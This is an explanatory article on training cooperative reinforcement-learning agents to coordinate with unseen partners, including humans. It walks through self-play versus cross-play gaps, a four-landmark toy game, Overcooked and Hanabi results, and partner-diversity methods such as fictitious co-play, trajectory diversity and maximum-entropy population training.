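# Training cooperative AI agents against diverse populations of partners

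## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which two or more programs, called agents, learn a joint task by trial and error. Each agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Agents trained together often become very good at working with each other, but they may fail almost completely with a person or an agent from another training run, even when the new partner is just as skilled and both benefit from the same result.

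Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unseen partner from the first episode, without further training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for cases where designers agree on a learning method but train their agents separately. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) uses it more broadly, as much recent work does, to include human players and partners produced by other methods.

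A common remedy is to train an agent with many different partners instead of one. But partners can differ in skill, route, timing, aims or habits, and it is not obvious which of these differences prepare an agent for strangers.

### One reward for two players

Most games in this field have two players and a shared reward. At each step both players act, the situation changes, and both receive the same number of points. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action a player could take, given everything the player has seen and done so far. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and the return is the total number of points in it. Since chance affects the return, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over very many episodes. The expected return when policy $a$ plays with policy $b$ is written $J(a, b)$.

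In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself or with a teammate that learns beside it, and training searches for a policy $a$ that maximizes $J(a, a)$, its score when paired with itself. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure how much worse agents do with strangers. Researchers run the same training program several times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes its chance events), and fill a square table with the score of every pairing. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and all other cells hold cross-play scores. The self-play–cross-play gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. If it is small, agents do about as well with strangers from the same program as with their own teammates.

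A best response to a partner $b$ is a policy $a$ that maximizes $J(a, b)$. A best response to a mix of partners maximizes the average of $J$ over that mix.

Self-play produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but those games are competitive. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that it fails here because the players share a reward. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that planned for a perfect opponent. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. When the reward is shared, an agent that plans for a perfect partner heads for an outcome worth 8, but the partner turns the other way and both get 1.

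Even agents that play perfectly can fail together, because many tasks have several equally good solutions. A convention is one such solution, and it works only if both players follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets two drivers avoid each other without knowing where the other is going. Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a point only if they pull the same one. The rules treat all the levers the same, so a pair that trains together can settle on any of them, while strangers can only guess and score 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, two strangers could both choose it because it is the only one that stands out. Agents trained by self-play avoid it, because a pair that has already agreed on a lever scores more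 with any of the other nine.

### Four landmarks, ten rounds

A slightly longer game shows what an agent can do about this. Two players must meet at one of four landmarks, north, east, south or west, which are equal in every respect. There are ten rounds. In each round both players choose a landmark at the same moment, earn one point if they chose the same one, and then see where the other went. (Sriraman and colleagues run experiments on close relatives of this game, one with twenty rounds of matching actions and one with six meeting places.)

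Suppose self-play produces an agent that always goes north. With its copy it scores 10, the highest possible score. A second training run is equally likely to settle on any of the four landmarks, so two agents from separate runs go to the same one with probability 1/4, and their expected score is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. A quarter of these pairs score 10, and the rest score 0 because they miss each other all ten times. They don't adjust after a miss because training with a copy that always goes the same way gives an agent no reason to look where its partner went.

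An agent could guess in round one and then go wherever its partner went the round before. With a fixed partner, its expected score is 1/4 of a point from the guess plus 9 points from the remaining rounds, or 9.25 in all. This is the best response to a mix of the four fixed partners, since no agent can do better than guess in round one. An agent made for one known partner would earn 10, because it would not have to guess.

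The figure of 9.25 also depends on the partner staying put. If two followers start at different landmarks, they swap places every round and never meet, so the expected value for a pair of followers falls back to 2.5. Sriraman and colleagues saw a related deadlock in a manufacturing game they designed, where each agent repeated non-committal actions while waiting for the other to commit.

If no partner in training ever goes west, the follower practises only with partners at north, east and south, and learns to open at one of these, say north. It scores 10, 9 and 9 with the three partners, an average of 9.33. No training reward ever depended on what it does after seeing a partner at the west landmark. It may have learned the general rule "go where the partner was", in which case it will score 9 with a west-goer. Or it may have learned three separate reactions, and with a west-goer it may keep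 going north and score nothing. Over all four kinds of partner, an agent that learned the rule averages 9.25, and one that keeps going north averages 7. Their training scores are identical, so telling them apart requires a test with a west-goer.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most experiments use a richer game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both cooks then receive 20 points. Each cook can step in four directions, stand still, or interact with the tile in front. In the original experiments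 an episode lasted 400 steps, so the score depends mostly on how many soups a pair can deliver in that time.

The five standard kitchens, or layouts, differ in what they demand of a pair. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents on each and then tried every pairing, with these average scores:

| Layout | What makes it hard | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
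| Cramped Room | Little space, so the cooks easily collide | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Both must travel round a narrow loop | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

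Two of the five layouts show practically no gap, so good cross-play results there are little evidence that a method works with strangers. On the other three the losses are large, but clashing conventions account for only part of them. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the gap to unfamiliar situations. A partner with slightly different timing or movements creates kitchen states that the agent never saw in training, and the agent fails even though its general plan would still work. When agents practised from such states, still only with their own copies, the gap shrank on all three layouts.

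Both kinds of failure occurred when Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with people. In Coordination Ring, the agents expected traffic to go in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into a human who came the other way until the human gave in. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, and waited for its soup while the human had started to fill the bottom one. The second failure casts doubt on cross-play as a test, because Asymmetric Advantages is the layout with no gap in the table. The two research teams trained their agents separately, so the comparison is loose. Still, agents trained by the same method can share a habit that a person lacks, and cross-play among them will not reveal it.

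Hanabi, the other main test game, is a card game for two to five players in which everybody sees all hands but their own. The team tries to lay out five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can spend a token to point out all cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Tokens are scarce, so good teams agree that a hint means more than it literally states. For *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents separately and then mixed them. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents that scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves scored 0 to 5 with one another. The agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to mark a card that its partner could throw away, while another used them to show which card to play. The scoring also made the drop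 larger, because Bard and colleagues gave no points to a team that lost its three lives through wrong plays, whereas much earlier work had counted the cards laid before that.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) nearly eliminated this failure in one game for agents from the same training program. It changed little more than one setting of a standard algorithm, the weight of a bonus for unpredictable actions. With a low weight, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play, where partners come from the same training run, and 15.45 in cross-play, where they come from different runs. With a weight five times as high, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. The bonus discourages an agent from committing to one of several equivalent conventions, so separate runs end up with compatible policies. In Yokai, another cooperative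 game, the gap closed only at weights so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Agreement between runs of one program also doesn't help with a partner who already holds a different convention, as a person may.

### The two-stage recipe

For such partners an agent has to adapt. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that the crux is to find a diverse set of partners to train it with, and the procedure they used has become the standard one. In stage one, a designer builds a partner population, a collection of policies $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that can all play the game. Their own choice, fictitious co-play, was to take self-play agents from many random seeds together with earlier, less skilled versions of each. In stage two, the designer freezes these policies and trains a new agent, the cooperator, to earn the highest average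 return with them:

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(c, p_i)$$

$c^{*}$ is a best response to a partner drawn uniformly at random from the population. Freezing the partners matters because if they kept learning, they could adapt to the cooperator, which would then not have to adapt to them. The cooperator also needs a memory so that it can work out which convention its partner follows. Sriraman and colleagues, for instance, use a network that keeps track of the episode so far. In the landmark game, a population of four frozen agents, one per landmark, is enough, because the best response to them is the follower, which scores 9.25 points.

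Some later methods add partners while the cooperator is already learning, and others weight partners unequally. But most of the new ideas and disagreements concern stage one.

### The coverage argument

Why should success with $p_1, \dots, p_n$ carry over to somebody else? Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, give the reasoning a formal shape. If the designer knew the test partners, the solution would be simple: train with exactly those. An agent that could recognise each of them, and then play the best response to it, would do as well as anyone can. The designer does not know them, but many partners call for the same response. It may therefore be enough to include at least one training partner for every response that some stranger could require. Spelled out, the case for the recipe has four premises:

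1. Every partner that the cooperator will meet resembles some partner in the training population, closely enough that a good response to one is a good response to the other.
2. A designer can build a population that includes those partners, without knowing who the strangers will be.
3. A single policy can tell the partners apart by what they do, early enough for it to matter, and respond well to each.
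4. The average return over the population is the right quantity to maximise.

Any of the four can be false. A stranger may do something that no training partner did, as the west-goer does. The method that generates partners may produce a hundred policies and still miss the one that matters. Two partners may behave alike until it is too late for the cooperator to treat them differently. And the average score can be fairly high even if the cooperator is useless to one partner. In the landmark game, for example, scores of 10, 9, 9 and 0 average 7.

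## Variety of random seed and skill: fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues varied their partner population in two easy ways, by training agents from different random seeds and by saving copies of each agent at different points in training. The name fictitious co-play comes from fictitious self-play, an older technique for competitive games in which an agent trains against its own past versions to avoid cycling through the same few strategies. Fictitious co-play is still in use. Zhang and colleagues compared their own agent with it in late 2026, using partners that included humans, and *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) also takes the weaker members of its partner population from unfinished training runs.

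### Ninety-six partners from thirty-two runs

The procedure has three steps.

1. The designer starts 32 self-play runs that differ only in the seed that sets the network's initial weights. Each run lasts a billion game steps, and every ten million steps the program saves a copy of the agent, known as a checkpoint.
2. From each run the designer keeps three checkpoints: the untrained agent from the very start, the fully trained agent from the end, and the one whose reward came closest to half of the final reward.
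3. The designer freezes all 96 agents and trains the cooperator with them, drawing one uniformly at random for each episode.

The different random seeds are meant to produce partners with different conventions. For example, two cooks who meet head-on can pass each other on either side, and separate runs may settle on different sides. The checkpoints from these runs provide partners with different levels of skill without extra training. Strouse and colleagues expected that practice with frozen partners, which never adapt, would prepare the cooperator to follow a person's lead.

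In the landmark game, training with a half-trained partner can teach an agent to allow for mistakes. Suppose the partner goes north with probability 0.7 in each round and to each other landmark with probability 0.1. The follower, which copies its partner's last move, also copies the mistakes, so after round one it meets this partner with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 per round. For an agent that goes to the landmark its partner has visited most often, that probability approaches 0.7 as the episode goes on. Both rules score 9.25 with fully trained partners, who never slip, so training with only such partners doesn't favor the better rule.

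### Why the partners learn apart

A designer could also let the partners learn together through population play, in which a group of agents plays in random pairs and every member keeps learning. But the shared reward tends to reduce variety in the group. Suppose 32 agents play the landmark game, and ten always go north, eight east, seven south and seven west. A random partner goes north with probability 10/32, so an agent going north expects 3.1 points, while one going south expects 2.2. Agents going south therefore gain by switching to north, and each switch raises the expected reward for going north. Unless the agents first learn to watch one another, all 32 end up going north.

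Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pick Your Battles* that if every agent trains with every other, they all have the same objective, and nothing pushes them to differ. Their experiments were in competitive games, including StarCraft. For fully cooperative games, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2020) found in *Investigating Partner Diversification Methods in Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that two widely used methods, partner sampling and population-based training, did not reliably introduce diversity, but training the partners beforehand worked. The idea of pre-trained partners is therefore older than fictitious co-play, which added the checkpoints and a large test with people.

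Population play with 32 agents did significantly better than self-play in the experiments of Strouse and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues had earlier tried a related method with a population of three, which Strouse and colleagues suspect was too small to keep any variety.

### How much the checkpoints contributed

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained three more versions with parts added or removed, a procedure called ablation. The first left out the two earlier checkpoints. The second kept them and also varied the design of the partners' networks, so that only some had a memory and some were much narrower than others. The third had the varied designs but no earlier checkpoints.

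All versions then played with three kinds of partner that none of them had met in training. The first was a human proxy, a policy trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to imitate the recorded actions of human players. The others were 60 self-play agents, which varied in seed, network design and stage of training, and a group of five untrained agents. The kitchens were close copies of the five standard Overcooked layouts, with tomatoes in place of onions. Scores are the number of soups delivered per 540-step episode, averaged over the five kitchens.

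| Held-out partner | Full method | Without earlier checkpoints | With varied network designs | Varied designs, without earlier checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When trained without the earlier checkpoints, the cooperator delivers less than half as many soups with the human proxy and almost none with an untrained partner. The result with the untrained partner is less surprising, since a third of the full population consists of untrained agents, and a cooperator trained only with experts never had to make and deliver soups alone. The human proxy is the better test because the training population contained nothing like it.

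Dropping the checkpoints also shrinks the population from 96 partners to 32, but the smaller population doesn't explain the loss. A cooperator trained with only 12 partners, all three checkpoints from each of four runs, still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, against 4.7 for one trained with 32 finished agents. Adding runs helped less. The score rose from 8.4 with four runs to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off, at 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128. So variety of skill mattered most in this experiment. It didn't test fewer than four runs, so it doesn't show how well the checkpoints of a single run would do.

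It is less clear that skill itself is what helps. A clumsy partner also blocks corridors, leaves pots half full and stands in odd places, so the cooperator gets practice in situations that two experts would never create. Gessler and colleagues closed part of the gap between self-play and cross-play with that kind of practice alone. The results for varied network designs also fit this explanation, since the variety helped only when the earlier checkpoints were missing, perhaps because a narrow network, or one without a memory, plays more clumsily.

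The benefit of checkpoints did not carry over to tests with scripted partners that differ in what they do, such as a cook who only fills pots or one who only serves. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) trained cooperators with four self-play runs, with and without checkpoints, and tested them with partners of this kind. The checkpoints made almost no difference in two of the games. In a landmark game with a top score of 2, the averages were 1.01 without them and 0.93 with them, and in a foraging game they were 0.81 and 0.80. In Overcooked the version with checkpoints did worse, 41 against 63, but both figures varied so much between repeats that the difference means little. Four runs make a small population, but the result is easy to understand. A half-trained agent that goes north still goes north, so adding it to the population does not help a cooperator that will have to work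 with an agent that goes west.

### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each kitchen, with agents in random order. After every second episode, players said which of the last two partners they preferred. They earned a fixed payment plus ten cents per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 corresponds to about 67 soups per player.

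People also played with agents from self-play and population play, and with an agent trained alongside imitations of humans. Carroll and colleagues had introduced this last approach, which here had only a small number of recorded games to learn from. Teams of a person and the fictitious co-play cooperator delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of these three agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and they did not do notably worse in any single kitchen. The version trained without earlier checkpoints also fell well behind when paired with people, as the tests with the human proxy had suggested.

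The preferences are weaker evidence than the scores. Players clearly preferred the cooperator to the self-play agent (p < 0.001) and to the one from population play (p = 0.011). Its lead over the agent trained with imitated humans was barely significant (p = 0.047), and in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination some of the other agents were sometimes more popular. Players also preferred the agent trained with imitated humans to the one from population play, although the two scored about the same, so people evidently care about something in a partner besides the score.

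An exploratory analysis of the recorded games suggests some possible reasons why the cooperator did well. It spent 35% of its time steps moving, and moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. More movement may mean fewer collisions, though the measure does not count collisions directly. One player remarked that some partners knew to walk around them, while others got stuck until the player moved aside. The human players rarely moved. The fictitious co-play cooperator had met such behaviour in training, but agents from self-play and population play never had.

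The second hint comes from the kitchens with two pots, where Strouse and colleagues measured how unevenly each player used them, on a scale from 0 (both equally) to 1 (only one). Humans scored 0.14 and the cooperator 0.11, while all the other agents strongly favoured a single pot. The same habit hurt the performance of Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages.

*A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later found the same ranking with artificial partners. Paired with new self-play agents, fictitious co-play scored 172.5 points in Cramped Room and 65.63 in Counter Circuit, while an agent trained with imitated humans scored 106.25 and 2.71. But the partners were self-play agents from several stages of training, the same kind that fictitious co-play trains with, so the result adds little evidence that the ranking holds with human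 partners.

### Seeds that do not diverge

Fictitious co-play trains agents in separate runs and relies on chance to make them differ. Teiletche and colleagues tested this in a game with four landmarks that were equally good meeting places. They trained five populations of four self-play agents each and recorded the landmark where each agent most often met its own copy. On average, a population covered 2.8 of the four landmarks. One population covered all four, and in another every agent settled on the west landmark.

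They describe this as a collapse, but chance explains it. If each run picks a landmark at random, four runs cover on average

$$4 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{4}\right) \approx 2.7$$

landmarks. In this game seeds did about as well as dice, and the cure is more runs. With 32 of them, the probability of missing a particular landmark is (3/4)³², or about one in 10,000.

Many more runs are needed if training favours one solution over another. Suppose a convention that some people use turns up in only one self-play run in a hundred. Then 32 runs miss it with probability 0.99³² ≈ 0.72, and a designer would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of including it. If self-play never finds the convention, adding more seeds will not help.

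The same study has a case close to that extreme. In an Overcooked kitchen where the agents earned points for each subtask, all 20 self-play agents spent most of their task actions on onions. On average, 44% of these actions went to fetching onions, 36% to loading them into the pot and 10% to fetching dishes. The share spent serving soup rounded to zero for all 20. These agents had not learned the whole task, so they are a poor stand-in for the fully trained partners of Strouse and colleagues, but the seeds all failed in the same way. A cooperator trained with such partners and their checkpoints never has to load a pot, and it never did when paired with the scripted partners. This is one of several later comparisons in which fictitious co-play scores poorly.

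Training settings can remove the variety altogether. Forkel and colleagues, whose bonus for unpredictable actions nearly closed the gap in Hanabi, also proved that there is always a finite bonus weight above which every starting point leads to the same joint policy. The proof assumes an idealised setting, with a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation and infinitely small learning steps.

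They illustrate it with a one-round game. Two players each get 2 points if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, lose 2 points if one chooses 1 and the other 2, and get 1 point if either chooses action 3. With a low weight, separate runs can settle on action 1 or on action 2. Above a threshold somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2, all runs come to favour the safe action 3. That is ideal for agents that only ever meet each other. But 32 such runs give a cooperator the same training partner 32 times. It gets no practice with a partner who always plays action 1, with whom it could have earned 2 points instead of 1. The variety of a seed population therefore depends partly on a setting that designers usually choose for other reasons.

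### Weak agents and human beginners

The earlier checkpoints represent partners who are still learning, but there is no particular reason to expect a human novice to make the same mistakes as a partly trained self-play agent.

Chess data make it possible to compare early checkpoints with weak human players. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took versions of Leela, a chess program that learns by self-play, from different stages of its training and measured how often each chose the move a human had played. They tested nine bands of player strength separately, with roughly 500,000 positions in each. The weakest version's highest match rate was 26%, with the weakest players, those rated around 1100. A much stronger version matched 40% of the same players' moves, so the early checkpoint is the worse choice for predicting a beginner. A model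 trained on games between players of about that strength matched 51%.

Weak checkpoints may still be useful training partners, because a cooperator can respond well to a partner without predicting its every move. Keeping out of the way and doing the missing work may be a good response to both a random agent and a confused person. The human study suggests that this is often enough in Overcooked. But novices also do sensible things that untrained agents don't. One participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, liked partners that let them hand over tomatoes and plates. An untrained agent doesn't plan to hand things over, so a cooperator learns little from it about accepting help.

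Strouse and colleagues list several limits of their method. The designer has to train and select the partners by hand, which takes time and lets the designer's biases into the population. Thirty-two runs were enough for Overcooked, but a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number. They tested the method in only one game, with a known and fixed reward. If people approach a task in a way that the reward does not capture, the method may produce poor partners for them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) starts from this problem. One remedy Strouse and colleagues propose is to reward the partners during training for behaving differently from one another, instead of relying on chance for variety.

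## Variety of action and trajectory: statistical measures

Rewarding partners for behaving differently requires a number that rises as their behaviour diverges. Two methods from 2021 use statistical measures that compare how likely each partner is to take each action, or to produce each whole episode, without using the score.

### Telling agents apart by their episodes

A trajectory is the full record of one episode, with every situation and every action in it. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe an agent by how probable it makes each trajectory, and compare agents with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P_i(\tau)$ be the probability that agent $i$ and its copy produce the trajectory $\tau$, and let $\bar P(\tau)$ be the average of these probabilities over all $n$ agents. Then

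$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\tau} P_i(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_i(\tau)}{\bar P(\tau)}$$

The divergence is zero if all agents behave alike and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if no two ever produce the same trajectory. It measures how much an observer learns on average, from watching one episode, about which agent is playing. In the landmark game, four agents that all go north have a divergence of 0, and four agents that each go to a different landmark have a divergence of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Computing the divergence requires no model of the game, because the probabilities of chance events appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only the agents' action probabilities.

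In a long episode this number hits its ceiling too easily, since one distinctive action is enough to give an agent away. Lupu and colleagues therefore discount action differences over time. For each step $t$ they replace the probability of the whole trajectory with

$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau) = \prod_{t'} \pi_i(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})^{\,\gamma^{|t-t'|}}$$

where $\pi_i(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes the recorded action in the recorded situation. They then average the logarithm of $\delta_{i,t}/\bar\delta_t$ over all steps, as well as over agents and trajectories. The setting $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ every action counts in full at every step, which gives back the ordinary divergence. At $\gamma = 0$ only the action at step $t$ counts.

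Suppose two agents act identically for nine rounds of the landmark game. In the tenth, one goes north with probability 0.99 and east with probability 0.01, and the other does the reverse. At $\gamma = 1$ their divergence is 0.64, close to the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for two agents. It falls to 0.21 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and to 0.06 at $\gamma = 0$. If the agents disagree this way in all ten rounds, their divergence is 0.69 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.64 at $\gamma = 0$, so only a low $\gamma$ clearly separates the two cases.

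A low $\gamma$ can also underrate important differences. If the players had to commit to a landmark in round one and then wait there, agents with incompatible conventions would differ in a single action, and $\gamma = 0$ would rate that difference as low as a pointless one in round ten. The discount controls how much of the episode a difference has to fill to score highly, regardless of how much the difference matters.

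### Partners and cooperator in one objective

The standard recipe freezes the partners before the cooperator starts to learn. Trajectory Diversity trains them together. With $c$ for the cooperator and $\alpha$ for the weight of the divergence, training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(c,\pi_i) + J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big] + J(c,c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

Each partner has to play well with a copy of itself and with the cooperator, and the partners have to differ from one another. Lupu and colleagues included the term $J(c,c)$ because they wanted cooperators from separate runs to work together.

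One test of the objective is a one-round game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column, from ten of each. Ten combinations are worth 1 point. Eight of them match a row with the column of the same number, from 3 to 10, and the other two match rows 1 and 2 with column 1. Cells next to the first eight are worth 0.02 if they lie in the same block, and all other cells are worth nothing. Column 1 is the sensible choice with a stranger because it works with either of two rows, but self-play can settle on any of the rewarded cells.

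Lupu and colleagues used a divergence term to train 50 two-agent populations, each with its own cooperator. The cooperators all learned to score the full point with copies of themselves and with each other. Another 50 cooperators, trained without the divergence term, did only slightly better than chance in cross-play, no better than agents trained alone.

The divergence term works here because two different partners can both earn the full point with the same cooperator only if one uses row 1 and the other uses row 2. This difference doesn't affect the score, and it helps separate training runs find the same safe solution. The result is little evidence of how well a cooperator would cope with partners whose conventions clash, which a one-round game can't test because the cooperator has no time to adapt.

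In a fuller paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) moved on to Hanabi. Their agents already used other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues that shuffles interchangeable features of a game, such as Hanabi's colours, so that agents can't build private codes on them. The scores, out of 25, were:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual agents | 24.24 | 23.65 |
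| Best response to a pool of agents | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| Best response to a pool with Trajectory Diversity | 24.22 | 24.09 |

Training with a pool of partners gave no benefit without the divergence term, which made the partners differ. Adding the term shrank the gap between self-play and cross-play scores from about half a point to 0.13. The standard errors are 0.07 or less, so the improvement is clear, although there was little room for improvement after other-play.

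Separate training runs in two-player Hanabi no longer need a partner population to produce agents that agree with each other. Forkel and colleagues reached 24.45 in cross-play without one, and without specifying which features are interchangeable. Researchers still build on Trajectory Diversity in other settings. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a separate population for each of several reward schemes and chooses each action by a vote among the resulting best responses.

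### A bonus for rare actions

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, compare single actions instead of whole episodes. Their measure is entropy, which says how unpredictable a choice is. If action $a$ has probability $p(a)$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

A certain choice has entropy 0, and a uniformly random choice among the six actions in Overcooked has $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$.

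One method averages the action probabilities of all agents in the population at each situation $s$ to get an average policy $\bar\pi$. Each agent plays with its own copy and receives the bonus $-\alpha \ln \bar\pi(a \mid s)$ for its action, in addition to the task reward. For an agent drawn at random from the population, the expected bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the average policy. If four out of five agents always turn left at a corner and the fifth always turns right, a left turn receives a bonus of $0.22\alpha$ and a right turn $1.61\alpha$. Because rarer actions receive larger bonuses, the population's behavior becomes more varied.

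Zhao and colleagues started from a more direct measure, the average entropy of the individual agents plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between all pairs of them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from policy $p$ to policy $q$ is $\sum_a p(a)\ln\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$. It grows without limit as $q$'s probability for an action that is likely under $p$ approaches zero, which can destabilize training. Comparing all pairs also takes time that grows with the square of the population size. They proved that the entropy of the average policy never exceeds their original measure. This entropy also stays below $\ln 6$, and the time needed to compute it grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

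### Practising with the hardest partners

For the second stage, Zhao and colleagues changed how often the cooperator meets each partner. Uniform sampling lets a cooperator neglect a difficult partner as long as easy ones keep its average up. They rank the partners by the cooperator's current score with them, from 1 for the highest score to $n$ for the lowest, and draw partner $i$ with probability

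$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}$$

Their experiments used $\beta = 3$, which gives four partners sampling probabilities of 1%, 8%, 27% and 64%. In the landmark game, a cooperator that failed only with the west-goer would spend nearly two thirds of its episodes with that partner until it improved. As $\beta$ grows, training comes closer to maximising the worst score instead of the average.

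A low score can also mean that the partner is bad at the game. The 15 members of the population in these experiments were the beginner, half-trained and best versions of five agents. If the five beginners rank lowest, the formula gives them 79% of all episodes, however little there is to learn from them.

The method comes with a weak guarantee for human partners. Suppose a person's probability for every action, in every situation, lies within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of some training partner's. Then the cooperator's expected score with that person is more than $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ times its worst score in the population, where $T$ is the number of steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a 400-step game of Overcooked, that factor is 0.018. So even with a person who plays almost exactly like a training partner, the guaranteed minimum is less than 2% of the worst training score. The result makes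 the coverage argument precise, but it can't explain why the method works in practice.

### Results in Overcooked

The maximum-entropy cooperator had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens when paired with a human proxy. Zhao and colleagues compared it with self-play, Trajectory Diversity, fictitious co-play and an older form of population training, averaging scores over five repeats. Removing the entropy bonus lowered the cooperator's scores, as did drawing its partners uniformly.

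They then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. On average across the kitchens, people scored higher with the maximum-entropy cooperator than with any other agent, and about as high as two people playing together. For self-play and the older population method, they reused scores that Carroll and colleagues had collected with the same procedure.

Zhao and colleagues gave fictitious co-play ten training runs, twice as many as their own method, and take their method's better result as a sign that its population is more varied for the same computing effort. But Strouse and colleagues needed about 32 runs of fictitious co-play before their scores levelled off. The experiment therefore shows that five runs with a bonus can beat ten without one, but not that the bonus beats a large population of ordinary seeds.

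In late 2026, Zhang and colleagues included a maximum-entropy cooperator in a study with 73 people on the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts. Their own agent, which had trained in many generated kitchens, scored significantly higher.

### Disagreement or coin flips

The two methods are closer than they look. Take the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the action in a single situation, and split the logarithm:

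$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\bar\pi(a)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\pi_i(a) - \sum_a \bar\pi(a)\ln\bar\pi(a)$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of the $\pi_i(a)$ is $\bar\pi(a)$. The first sum is minus the average entropy of the individual agents, and the second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average policy. Rearranged:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i) + \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

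So a population can collect the entropy bonus in two ways. Its members can disagree, or each of them can act at random.

The entropy of a population's average policy doesn't distinguish differences between agents from randomness within each agent. If one agent always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy is half and half, with entropy $\ln 2$. Neither agent is random, so all of this entropy comes from divergence between them. Two identical agents that each flip a coin have the same average policy and the same entropy, but their divergence is zero. A cooperator trained with the first pair has to learn to tell two partners apart. With the second pair, there is only one partner to learn about, and its past choices don't help predict its next one.

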